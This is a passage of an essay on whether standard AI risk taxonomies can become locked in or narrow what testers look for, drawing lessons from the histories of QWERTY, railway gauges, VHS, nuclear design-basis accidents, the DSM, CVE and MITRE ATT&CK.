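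Lists of deliberate misuse have also included some harms before they were reported. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, warned that criminals could use synthetic speech to impersonate people. In March 2019, a caller who sounded like the head of a British energy firm's German parent company persuaded the firm's chief executive to transfer €220,000. The firm's insurer attributed the voice to AI software, but nobody caught the caller or recovered the program.

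Counting only such successes would be as misleading as counting only late categories. A broad heading like "negative side effects" fits so many accidents that it was almost certain to come true, while a specific one like "synthetic speech for impersonation" could have turned out wrong. A fair score would also include listed failures that never happened and failures that no list had named. Even a precise warning may not change much by itself. A report on AI risks had listed voice impersonation 13 months before the energy firm's chief executive took the call, but this did not help him when he heard what sounded like his boss's slight German accent.

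## What contests between technical standards show about lock-in

AI risk lists are only a few years old, so nobody can yet tell how hard it will be to abandon one after decades of use. Standards for keyboards, railways and video recorders have much longer histories, and economists have debated whether each is an example of lock-in.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard became the standard example of lock-in after David (1985) told its history in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms that carried the letters jammed when struck in quick succession, and Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jamming. The firearms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics more or less completed the QWERTY layout. Sales were slow, and in 1880 the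 United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines.

Rivals soon built typewriters that could not jam in this way. Two of these machines used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. QWERTY still won, which David attributes to touch typing, a method teachers developed on Remington's machines in the late 1880s. Offices wanted the keyboard most typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. Retraining a typist was expensive, while building a typewriter with a different layout was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. By 1905 the main rivals were also offering QWERTY. David concluded that the industry had settled too early "on the wrong system".

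Calling QWERTY "wrong" depends on comparing it with the keyboard August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior, a case they also made for general readers in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In the Navy study, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak became 75% faster, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the researchers compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. The averaging made the QWERTY typists look faster at the start and slower at the end, and its effect on the starting speed alone cut their measured gain by almost half. According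 to Earle Strong, a later researcher, Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, ran the experiment himself.

Strong ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to reach their old QWERTY speed on a Dvorak keyboard. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. In a smaller study in 1973, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of practice. With that gain, a typist would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to make up for the training time. Practising on QWERTY for 104 hours might have helped just as much.

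The claim that the world is stuck with a much worse keyboard now has little support. David's account of how typists and machines reinforced each other has held up better. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that QWERTY faced real competition, since newspapers of the time reported typists setting speed records on other layouts. Their argument that employers would have pursued the huge returns the Navy reported is less convincing because, as David points out, an employer who pays for training can lose the typist to another firm. Strong's test also concerned experienced typists, so it is weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn.

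Annotators and filters trained on the same AI risk definitions are fairly close counterparts to typists and their typewriters. But the keyboard dispute also shows that a risk list's age and popularity are not enough to establish that it is locked in. That requires comparing it with an alternative, preferably by someone who did not write the alternative.

The comparison with keyboards fails because faults are easier to see in a keyboard than in a list of risks. A typist can time two keyboards to find out which is faster. If a tester's list lacks a hazard, the test results won't show the gap, and may even look better because of it. A keyboard that draws few complaints is probably adequate, but a risk list might draw few because nobody has looked for what it omits.

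### How railways changed their gauge

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails, and a train built for one gauge generally cannot run on another. The engineer George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, to the gauge of the coal lines where he had worked before, plus half an inch. American engineers visited the railway and copied its gauge, some only roughly. In 1832, New York's railroad commissioners advised that the rails should be "about five feet" apart (quoted in Puffert 2000, *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*). By then North America had four gauges between 4 feet 8.5 inches and 5 feet.

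New railway lines almost always matched their neighbours, so one early choice could settle the gauge of a whole region. The promoters of an Ohio railway bought a locomotive left over from a cancelled order, reportedly because they liked its whistle, and laid their track to fit it. That gauge, 4 feet 10 inches, then spread across most of the state. Most of the first lines in the South used 4 feet 8.5 inches, but the region ended up with 5 feet because its main network grew out of a 5-foot line from Charleston.

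By the 1860s North America had nine gauge regions. Puffert calculated how much of the continent's network a train could reach, from an average starting point, without meeting a different gauge. In 1865 the figure was 18%. More than half of all track had the same gauge, 4 feet 8.5 inches, but it lay in three separate regions, so a train could not reach all of it. The figure rose to 42% in 1870 and 68% in 1885, as long-distance grain traffic grew and companies merged. Some railways also paid others to change. Two American companies covered much of the cost of a third rail across Ontario, which let trains of either gauge use the line.

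The cost of converting railways to a different gauge varied widely. Puffert estimates $150 a mile for track and equipment in the South, where workers could often pull up the spikes, push one rail inwards and hammer in new spikes. On the Ohio and Mississippi Railroad in 1871, converting the track alone cost $1,066 a mile, and converting each locomotive cost another $5,060. Converting one narrow-gauge line cost $7,500 a mile.

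The South was the last large region to change gauge. A railway in its interior that switched alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours, so the companies had to move together. Gross (2019) points out in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* that these railways were running a cartel, which most accounts leave out. The cartel fixed prices, inspected members' accounts and held an annual convention. Members decided to convert at the 1885 convention and settled the details in February 1886. They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for trains to run on both.

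Southern railroads stopped traffic on 30 May 1886, and over the next 36 hours workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The Louisville & Nashville Railroad hired 8,000 men to convert its 2,000 miles in a day, according to Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*. The share of Southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

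Gross puts the total cost of the gauge change at $1.2 million or more. One railway spent about 1.6 times the annual direct cost of its breaks in gauge, so it could expect to recover the money fairly quickly. On shorter routes, rail's share of freight from the North rose from 40% to 56%, while steamships' share fell. The cartel did not lower its prices, and total shipments on the routes Gross studied did not measurably increase. The railways therefore kept most of the financial gain, and the prospect of that gain had probably helped persuade them to pay for the change.

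A large group can drop a standard almost overnight if its members already meet, have the resources to change and trust each other to follow through. The leading AI laboratories could use a standards body in a similar way, without fixing prices. They might agree on a date for adopting a revised risk list and report results under both versions for a few months beforehand.

But the Southern railways were joining a standard that most of the continent already used. Persuading everyone to leave the majority standard for a new one is much harder, and it has not happened with railway gauge. Puffert found that most railway engineers today would prefer a somewhat wider track, although they expect only a small benefit. The events of 1886 are therefore evidence that a small group can give up its own risk list for a popular one, but weaker evidence that everyone can replace a popular list that turns out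 to be poor.

Australia's railways show how a mismatch between standards can last when the owners cannot agree on who should pay to fix it. In the early 1850s three colonies planned to use the same gauge, but New South Wales hired a new engineer and switched to a different one after Victoria had already ordered its equipment. Puffert (2001) reports in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* that fixing the mismatch would have cost £15,000 to £20,000 in 1853, £2.4 million in 1897 and £12.1 million in 1913. The separate government railways argued for decades over how to divide the bill before the national government sponsored single-gauge routes linking the state capitals between 1957 and 1982.

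Spain also has its own gauge, but during routine maintenance it installs concrete sleepers that fit standard gauge too, which makes a later change cheaper. Laboratories can similarly make it easier to change taxonomies later by keeping models' full answers and incident details.

A train can't run on track of the wrong gauge, but a laboratory with an unusual risk list can still test its models and read other laboratories' reports. This makes it easier for one laboratory to leave a shared list, but it also makes a joint change less urgent. The content of a list also matters more than the exact width of a track. Any of several gauges would have served the railways well as long as everyone used it, but laboratories could all adopt the same new risk list and still miss the same hazard.

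### VHS and Betamax

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in 1975. The Japanese company JVC followed in 1976 with VHS, which used a different cassette. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, found that the two formats were closely comparable in cost and performance. Betamax's share of their combined production nevertheless fell from 56% in 1977 to 40% in 1978 and 20% in 1984. Betamax sales still rose for most of that time, but VHS grew much faster.

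VHS's clearest advantage was recording time. The table shows the longest time each format offered as new machines and tapes came out.

| Date | Betamax | VHS |
|---|---|---|
| May 1975 | 1 hour | Not yet on sale |
| October 1976 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| March 1977 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| October 1977 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| October 1978 | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| March 1979 | 4.5 hours | 4 hours |
| August 1979 | 4.5 hours | 6 hours |

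In 1974, the American electronics company RCA gave 200 trial recorders to customers and concluded that they needed at least two hours of recording time. In 1977 it asked for a machine that could record a whole football game. Matsushita, JVC's parent company, assigned 70 engineers to the problem and doubled the VHS recording time in two months. Several other American brands then joined the VHS group because they expected RCA's choice to win.

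Sony and JVC also treated potential partners differently. Sony had started preparing its factories before it approached other firms, and it refused to build machines for them to sell under their own names. When Hitachi asked for a licence in 1975, Sony refused because it was still improving the design. JVC supplied Hitachi with finished recorders and let its partners help develop the format. By 1984 the VHS group had 40 companies and the Betamax group had 12.

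VHS was already beating Betamax before film rental became popular, and rental mostly sped up its win. In the late 1970s, three quarters of American video recorder owners bought no recorded tapes. But RCA gave away two films with each recorder in 1978, and its partner in the offer built up the capacity to copy 2.4 VHS tapes for every Betamax tape. When rental took off in the 1980s, shops stocked more VHS films because more customers had VHS machines, and the larger selection led new customers to buy VHS machines too. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won without rental, though Betamax might have survived as a second format.

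It is hard to argue that the better product lost when VHS beat Betamax. Betamax's picture was at least as good and may have been slightly better, and Sony introduced several features first, such as wireless remote control. But VHS could record for longer during most of the years that decided the contest, which was probably more important to someone who wanted to record a film while out for the evening. The result was also not settled early. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated other ways the American market could have developed and found no irreversible critical mass.

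For risk lists, Sony's defeat suggests that an early lead is less valuable than it looks, and that a later list could overtake the first if others can easily adopt and adapt it. In this analogy, filters and test software correspond to films. The analogy is weaker in that most households bought only one recorder, while a laboratory can use several lists. *Winners take some* (2013) argues that several digital standards can coexist where conversion between them is cheap and perfect, and gives flash memory cards as an example. Crosswalks between risk lists can be cheap but are rarely perfect.

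Buyers could also judge recording time, because a short tape ran out before the end of the film. Users of a risk list can probably judge its length, the clarity of its definitions and its supporting software in the same way. A list could beat its rival on all of these and still cover fewer real hazards, because coverage is the hardest quality for users to check.

### Whether lock-in is common

Liebowitz and Margolis conclude from cases like these that good examples of lock-in to an inferior product are "largely fictional". Hossain and Morgan ran an experiment and found no groups stuck on a worse platform. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes them as saying that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists". David claimed less than his critics sometimes suggest. He wrote that his story did not establish how often such things happen, though he believed there were many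 more cases to find.

The sceptics are right about consumer products, at least on this evidence. Manufacturers had produced nearly 214 million VHS recorders by the end of 1988, but buyers still moved to DVDs once they could see the improvement.

Railway gauge fits their view less well. An unsigned article in an American railway journal warned in 1832 that mixed gauges would cause "an infinitude of vexations, transfers and delays", and they did. Puffert attributes the cost mainly to poor foresight rather than a failure of markets, and considers it fairly small in North America because conversion was cheap. In Australia everybody knew a common gauge would be better, but linking the state capitals with one still took more than a century.

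Three famous cases are too few to show how common lock-in is, and economists noticed these because they looked like mistakes. But they do suggest where lock-in is most likely. The Australian railways had separate owners and no agreed way to share the cost of converting to a common gauge, which grew every year. Organisations that share a risk list also have separate owners and may disagree about who should pay to revise it, although a revision should cost far less.

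### Winning a standards contest

In *The Art of Standards Wars*, Shapiro and Varian (1999) studied dozens of contests between technical standards and identified seven assets that help a company win. Lecture slides from National Chiao Tung University (2006) list all seven. The table compares how these assets worked for video recorders with what a body promoting a risk list might have.

| Asset | Video recorders | Risk lists |
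|---|---|---|
| Installed base | Sony led until 1977 and still lost | Past results, labelled data and software that use the list |
| Intellectual property | JVC licensed VHS widely | Little control over categories, which others can copy; more over official test items and grades |
| Ability to innovate | Matsushita doubled the recording time in two months | Fast revisions, such as MITRE's monthly releases |
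| Moving first | Sony started 17 months before JVC | Being the first to cover a new subject, such as agent privacy |
| Manufacturing | Matsushita could make 100,000 recorders a month in 1978 | Capacity to write prompts, run tests and label answers |
| Complementary products | Films on VHS | Filters, attack code and crosswalks |
| Reputation | RCA's name in the American market | NIST's official standing, or respected reviewers |

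Most of these assets therefore exist in some form for risk lists. Governments have one more, because a legislature can legally require companies to use a particular list.

*The Art of Standards Wars* recommends exploiting an early start, managing buyers' expectations and building alliances. According to the lecture slides, building up users early is risky when technology is changing quickly or the product is still imperfect. Both conditions apply to AI risk lists, so a body that builds up users early may tie them to categories it will soon want to change.

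If other groups expect MLCommons's draft list of agent privacy risks to become the usual basis for testing, some may decide not to develop their own even before the draft is finished. That would avoid duplicated work, but it could also prevent the lists most likely to include risks that MLCommons had missed.

Alliances seem the most useful tactic for a nonprofit, which can offer contributors influence over its risk list instead of money. JVC won over manufacturers partly by giving them a say in how VHS developed, and MITRE has likewise involved companies in expanding ATLAS. Contributors from different fields can fill gaps in a list. Hitachi had no video format of its own to give up when it joined the VHS group, but a team that abandons its own risk list to join a larger project removes an independent check on it, unless the team keeps testing for risks that the larger list leaves out.

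## Standard hazard lists in nuclear power, psychiatry and computer security

Nuclear power, psychiatry and computer security each adopted a standard list of things that can go wrong. People in each field worked from its list for years and then argued about what it had led them to neglect. Their histories are therefore evidence about how a standard can narrow what people look for. The histories of keyboards, railway gauges and video formats are evidence only about lock-in, because nobody uses those standards to decide what to look for.

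### Designing a reactor for the worst pipe break

In the 1950s, American engineers had too little operating experience to calculate how often a reactor would fail. Regulators instead chose a set of severe hypothetical accidents, called design-basis accidents, and required designers to show that a plant could withstand them. The most prominent was a sudden break in one of the large pipes that carry cooling water to the reactor. Many people assumed that a plant able to survive this could also survive anything smaller.

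The list made licensing easier to manage because every designer had to answer the same questions and regulators could check the answers in the same way. Regulators also relied on cautious engineering assumptions and on "defence in depth", which means giving a plant several barriers so that radiation stays inside even if one of them fails. The last barrier is the containment building around the reactor.

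*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes an early warning from General Electric (GE), a reactor manufacturer, that the list of design-basis accidents overlooked small mishaps that could turn into serious ones. In 1966 experts realised that the fuel in the large new reactors could melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment building. GE offered to make emergency cooling extremely reliable if the government let designers assume that the containment building would never have to deal with a badly damaged core. It gave the warning while arguing for this trade.

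The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors at the time, refused to relax its containment requirements in exchange. But one of its task forces agreed that emergency cooling could be reliable enough to make a meltdown not credible. After officials decided that meltdowns were not credible, the AEC largely stopped funding research on the behaviour of molten fuel and shifted to tests of emergency cooling. This is unusually direct evidence that ruling out a hazard narrowed safety research.

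### What the 1975 safety study found

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability of a major accident, and its leaders hoped his answer would reassure the public. The project took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced the AEC as regulator in January 1975 and published the results that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*.

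Rasmussen's team combined event trees with fault trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. Fault trees, like the one for the car that wouldn't start, supply the probabilities for those branches.

An invented example shows why this can change which accidents look important. Suppose a plant has a large pipe break once in 10,000 years and a small one once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling fails in one in 100 large breaks and one in 50 small ones, because operators have more time to make a mistake in a slow accident. Large breaks would melt the fuel once in a million years, and small breaks once in 50,000. The small breaks contribute 20 times as much to the risk, but engineers who ranked accidents by break size would study them last.

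The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Regulators had been thinking of it as one in a million. For the 72 reactors operating in the United States in 1979, the team's estimate implied an average of one meltdown about every 280 years, compared with one about every 14,000 years at the regulators' figure. According to Wellock, the main contributors to the risk were seemingly minor events, such as small breaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once.

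Critics attacked the study's data, calculations and comparisons with everyday risks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) partly rejected it in January 1979. The criticism was largely justified, but it may also have made the finding about small breaks easier to ignore. The NRC began to apply the study's insights only after the accident two months later.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, equipment malfunctioned at the Three Mile Island 2 plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve in the cooling system opened and failed to close. The open valve had the same effect as a small break in a pipe. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. The plant lost cooling water for more than two hours.

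More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The instruments showed the temperature and pressure of the cooling water, but none showed directly that this combination meant the water was turning to steam. The operators turned off the emergency cooling, which would otherwise have kept the incident fairly minor. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an industry fact sheet, adds that they later shut down the main pumps because these were vibrating, and that about half of the fuel melted.

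The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), or Kemeny Commission, blamed the operators' actions partly on how the industry had chosen which accidents to study. Regulators and companies had asked "What is the worst kind of equipment failure that can occur?" and had developed a "preoccupation" with large pipe breaks.

A large break requires such a fast response that machines have to handle it, so engineers who planned for large breaks had little reason to think about operators. A small break develops slowly, and its outcome may depend on operators making the right decisions. The Kemeny Commission thought the focus on large breaks might explain why the control room was so poor at helping people through a slow accident. It also found the operators' training greatly deficient and their procedures confusing.

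Emergency planning had a similar weakness. The plant's owner had calculated the area where it needed to plan to protect residents by assuming a very serious accident. But the method allowed such a high dose of radiation that the area extended only 2 miles from the plant. During the real accident, which was far less serious, the NRC considered evacuating people as far as 20 miles away.

When the Kemeny Commission examined what might have happened if all the fuel had melted, it soon approached "the limits of our engineering knowledge" about molten fuel, concrete, steel and water. The AEC had moved its research away from this subject about twelve years earlier.

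Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, objected in *Supplemental view by Thomas H. Pigford* that people had known about, analysed and predicted this type of accident. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor system, had warned in a memo that operators had mistakenly turned off emergency cooling during a similar incident elsewhere. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none.

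So people discovered the problem despite the list, but the list probably made it seem less urgent. The organisations involved were also bad at passing on warnings, which a new category might not have fixed. Giving a problem a category can also make it easier to postpone. The Kemeny Commission found that once the NRC had labelled a safety problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants, the agency could license an individual plant without solving it.

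### What the old list protected

The strongest defence of the design-basis approach is that it left the plant with a containment building, where most of the radiation stayed. The Kemeny Commission's report included a projection of 0.7 additional cancer deaths among the roughly 2 million people living within 50 miles, about 325,000 of whom would eventually die of cancer for other reasons. The commission considered the main health effect to be severe but short-lived mental stress, and it estimated the financial cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

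It also calculated that the containment building and the rock beneath it would very probably have prevented a large release even if the fuel had melted completely, though it could not be certain. A strong enough barrier built for one kind of accident can therefore protect a plant fairly well against another that its designers barely studied.

GE was right about the gap in the list, but its remedy would have let the containment building be designed to withstand less. At Three Mile Island the operators turned off the emergency cooling that GE wanted to rely on. Nobody can say whether a weaker building would have failed, but the AEC's caution looks sensible in hindsight. Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser quoted by Wellock, defended "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". His argument doesn't depend on the list containing the right accidents, so some of the credit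 belongs to defence in depth rather than to the list.

The accident that changed the NRC's priorities came about 13 years after GE's warning. Afterwards, the Kemeny Commission recommended continuing studies of small breaks and multiple failures, with particular attention to human error, and regulators used probabilistic assessment more.

Even this method covers only the accidents that analysts include. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded in 1975 that it could not prove the study had covered every important sequence, although it thought a significant omission unlikely. In a later risk study, it reported that further analysis and experience had uncovered new types of failure, including one in the seals of the pumps that circulate cooling water. Estimating probabilities corrected the neglect of small breaks, but analysts still had to keep looking for accidents to include.

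### How psychiatrists came to agree on diagnoses

In the early 1970s, schizophrenia seemed to be twice as common in the United States as in Britain. *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Hyman, 2010) attributes much of the difference to how doctors used the diagnosis. American psychiatrists applied it to both short-lived and chronic illness, while British psychiatrists kept it for chronic illness. The diagnosis mattered to patients because lithium helps people with bipolar disorder but not people with schizophrenia.

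The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, or DSM, is the American Psychiatric Association's list of mental disorders. Its first two editions gave little guidance on how to reach a diagnosis. The third, DSM-III, came out in 1980 with explicit criteria that its developers had tested to see whether different clinicians would reach the same diagnosis. It required six months of continuous illness for schizophrenia, and the gap between American and British rates of schizophrenia diagnosis disappeared. Some patients were rediagnosed with bipolar disorder, which meant they might be offered lithium.

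A clear rule can make clinicians agree even if it is arbitrary. Hyman points out that no evidence supported the six-month cut-off in particular, and the International Classification of Diseases later settled on one month. Similarly, AILuminate's raters can agree by applying clear rules, whether or not those rules are correct.

The criteria for major depression show another limit of such agreement. A patient needs at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients with five symptoms each must share at least one, but they may share no others. Two psychiatrists could agree that both patients have major depression even though the patients' illnesses are very different.

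### When categories become real

Hyman directed the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main US funder of research in the field, from 1996 to 2001. He objects mainly to what philosophers call reification: people came to treat the manual's categories as real entities, when they were only useful working definitions. He calls the result an "epistemic prison". Researchers mostly recognized this when they discussed the manual in general, he writes, but the diagnoses still controlled which questions they could ask, and perhaps which ones they could imagine.

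Journal editors and the reviewers who assessed NIMH applications almost always wanted studies to use DSM criteria. Drug regulators took the criteria as the scientific community's view of which conditions a new treatment could target. According to ISKO's encyclopedia entry on the DSM, American insurers also routinely require a DSM diagnosis before they pay for care, and a diagnosis can oblige a school to give a child extra support.

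Schizophrenia is the clearest example of a gap with practical consequences. Existing drugs reduced hallucinations and delusions, but many patients remained severely disabled by problems with working memory and control of their thoughts. By 1996 researchers had shown how much of the disability came from these cognitive problems. Because the DSM criteria drew on an older understanding of the illness, they didn't mention these problems.

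The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore held that it could not, on its own, recognise cognitive symptoms as a target for new drugs. A company that developed a treatment for them had no clear route to approval. To create one, NIMH, the FDA, universities and drug companies had to hold a series of meetings, which researchers described in print in 2005. Working around this one omission took around nine years, even with the country's main research funder pushing for it.

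This is good evidence that a missing category can hold back work on a problem that experts already understand. It is weaker evidence that a missing category can prevent discovery, since researchers had found the cognitive symptoms while the DSM was in use. Hyman also acknowledges that the obstacles were partly scientific.

Genetic research may have suffered in a way that was harder to repair. Many groups in the 1990s collected only enough information about their patients to assign a DSM diagnosis, so when the results were negative, they had little else to use to group the patients differently. Hyman thinks the definitions might have doomed these expensive projects, but he also says the genetic methods of the time were inadequate, so better categories might not have saved them.

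*The Phenomenology of Major Depression* compares the DSM criteria with descriptions in psychiatric textbooks. Of 18 symptoms and signs in the textbooks, the criteria cover 10 and leave out five, including anxiety and slowed speech. According to the paper, clinicians can reasonably use a short list to recognise depression, but they shouldn't assume that depression consists of the symptoms on the list.

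The manual carried a warning about how to use it, but Hyman doubts that such warnings, "if read at all", stop readers from treating diagnostic categories as real things. A similar warning had little effect in the fault-tree experiment.

These problems don't make the categories arbitrary. Psychiatrists recognise similar patterns of schizophrenia, autism and bipolar disorder across countries, and a close relative of someone with schizophrenia has about nine times the usual risk of developing it. Hyman himself wants to keep a shared language. His account is also only one well-placed participant's view, and there is no record of how psychiatric research would have developed if each clinic had kept its own definitions.

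### An alternative for researchers

NIMH began work on its own framework, the Research Domain Criteria, in 2009. It starts from functions such as working memory and responses to threats and rewards. A researcher using it might recruit patients with different diagnoses and ask whether those who respond weakly to rewards have something in common. In 2013, shortly before the fifth edition of the DSM came out, NIMH's director Thomas Insel announced that the institute would move its research away from DSM categories.

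The framework let researchers get funding for studies that ignored the old diagnostic boundaries. One large project with a similar approach used tests of brain function to sort patients with psychosis into three groups that cut across schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. But the framework did not produce a new manual for clinics, which was never its immediate purpose, and the fifth edition of the existing manual kept most of the old categories.

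A serious alternative to DSM-III took 29 years to appear, and it changed research much more than diagnosis. Hyman, who was on the committees revising the DSM and the international classification, describes why the categories are so hard to replace. New criteria can make it difficult to apply old estimates of how common a disorder is and, to some degree, old drug trials. They can also disrupt insurance and other administrative systems. Even people who agree that the present list is poor would face these problems in replacing it.

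In psychiatry, the pressure for change came from a series of disappointing results and a funder with both a reason to object and the budget to pay for an alternative, rather than from an accident.

### Giving software flaws a common name

Computer security started from a more basic problem: nobody could tell when two tools were reporting the same flaw. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, give an example from their work on MITRE's own security. A flaw discovered in 1991 let intruders access shared files by guessing an identifier. One database called it "nfs-guess", a scanning tool called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and an official advisory covered it along with other flaws under a title about software patches.

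Without common names, Mann and Christey also could not work out how many different flaws there were or which tool missed the most. For flaws in the same file-sharing system, the scanning tool had 13 tests, one database returned 20 entries, and another returned 4.

Their solution was a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, which gives every known flaw one name and a short description. Matching every pair of n databases directly takes n(n − 1) ÷ 2 crosswalks, while matching each one to a central list takes only n, so 20 databases need 20 crosswalks instead of 190. Matching through a central list loses some precision, because two databases may each fit the list imperfectly.

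Mann and Christey left out any system for classifying the flaws because experts disagreed about how to do it, and they thought it would be a mistake to wait for agreement. They compared the situation to chemistry, where Antoine Lavoisier and his colleagues listed 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements in his periodic table. A plain list let chemists communicate while they were still working out how to categorize the elements.

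MITRE published the list in September 1999, eight months after the proposal. Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) reports that security companies immediately announced compatible products. An email by Doty (1999), in *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*, quotes a less enthusiastic response from Marcus Ranum, whose company sold intrusion detection software. Ranum expected his team to wait to adopt CVE names unless customers demanded them, because the team would first have had to add more than 500 of its own alerts to the list.

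Customers evidently did want them. Shostack + Friends' *Happy Birthday, CVE!* (2006) reports that more than 230 products and services were taking part in MITRE's compatibility programme by January 2006. Companies could join without giving up their own databases, which must have made the decision easier.

There is little evidence that CVE narrowed the search for flaws. A researcher who finds a new flaw can request a new entry without anyone having to redefine the old ones. A company can even use the list to find gaps in its tools by counting how many known flaws each one covers, although this count leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet.

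### How ATT&CK became a checklist

CVE names individual software flaws. ATT&CK, another MITRE project and the model for ATLAS, sorts what attackers do into tactics and techniques. Security staff can use it to explain an alarm. For example, if a program starts deleting a computer's activity logs, security software can label this as an attempt to remove evidence and show how it fits into a larger attack.

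Products that watch for attacks on individual computers rely largely on detection rules, each of which searches for a particular pattern of activity. Developers usually tag each rule with an ATT&CK technique, so it is easy to calculate a product's coverage, the share of techniques for which it has at least one rule. In a 2020 survey, 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked.

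*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) tested whether that figure means much. The researchers collected the rules of three commercial products in October 2022 and compared them with the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. The last column counts only techniques for which a product had a rule that its own developers rated high or critical, for severity at Carbon Black and for risk at the other two.

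| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Coverage | Coverage by highly rated rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |

About half of Splunk's and Elastic's coverage therefore came from rules that an analyst might well give the lowest priority. The coverage figure also doesn't reflect how thoroughly a product deals with each technique, because a technique counts as covered whether it has one rule or many. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, while roughly one technique in ten had a single rule.

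None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, or 28%. Virkud and colleagues found a plausible reason for all but two of these gaps. For 21 techniques, the available detection methods did not work well, often because they would set off too many false alarms. Other techniques take place where the product can't monitor them, such as an attacker reading about a company's staff on social media. A developer who tried to reach 100% coverage would have to add many rules that work poorly.

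### The same attack under different labels

Virkud and colleagues also checked whether the products gave the same attack the same label. They found 37 threats, such as particular viruses or criminal groups, that at least two products named in their rules. For 19 of these threats, no two products had any techniques in common. The techniques matched completely for only one threat.

Some disagreement is reasonable, because a criminal group does many things and each product may detect a different one. But products also disagreed when their rules were almost identical. Elastic and Splunk both had a rule for suspicious use of a tool that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled this as an attacker communicating with a computer, while Splunk labelled it as an attacker stealing data. An analyst could misjudge the attacker's goal, and a consultant could tell a company that it had a gap when its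 software already caught the attack.

The common vocabulary thus produced less agreement than expected. A MITRE staff member told the researchers that the variety might be good. Two descriptions may help an experienced analyst understand an incident better than one would, but inconsistent labels also mean that a buyer comparing coverage percentages can see the same number for products that offer quite different protection.

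The evidence that ATT&CK narrowed what companies look for is mixed. The three products' priority rankings of techniques were similar, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Their developers may have copied ATT&CK's emphasis, or they may have faced the same attackers and technical limits. Developers had a commercial reason to cover as many techniques as possible but still left out around half, so the list evidently did not dictate what they built. Virkud and colleagues didn't test how well the products caught attacks that ATT&CK omits.

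ATT&CK's effect on buyers looks clearer. At least 19 security companies had used ATT&CK in their advertising. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often relied on such advertisements and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". That belief doesn't account for attacks outside the list. MITRE includes only behaviour that people have repeatedly verified, so new methods are missing by design. MITRE's staff said the most common misconception was that ATT&CK covered everything.

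MITRE's guidelines already warned users not to treat the techniques as boxes on a bingo card. This misuse was still widespread in 2024, at least four years after the survey found that most professionals judged products by ATT&CK. No single disaster had shown buyers what a coverage figure could hide, and sellers and consultants benefited from having a simple number to offer.

### Comparing the three fields

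The times in the table run from a clear early warning to a substantial change in practice, where there was one.

| Field | Gain from a shared list | Evidence of narrowing | Time to correction | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The same accidents to check for every plant | Strong: little attention to small breaks, operators or molten fuel | About 13 years | A serious accident |
| Psychiatry | Diagnoses that matched across countries | Strong for drug development, less certain for research in general | About 9 years for one omission; most categories remain | Pressure from a research funder |
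| Computer security (CVE) | Records that tools could match | Little | New entries added continually | Each newly found flaw |
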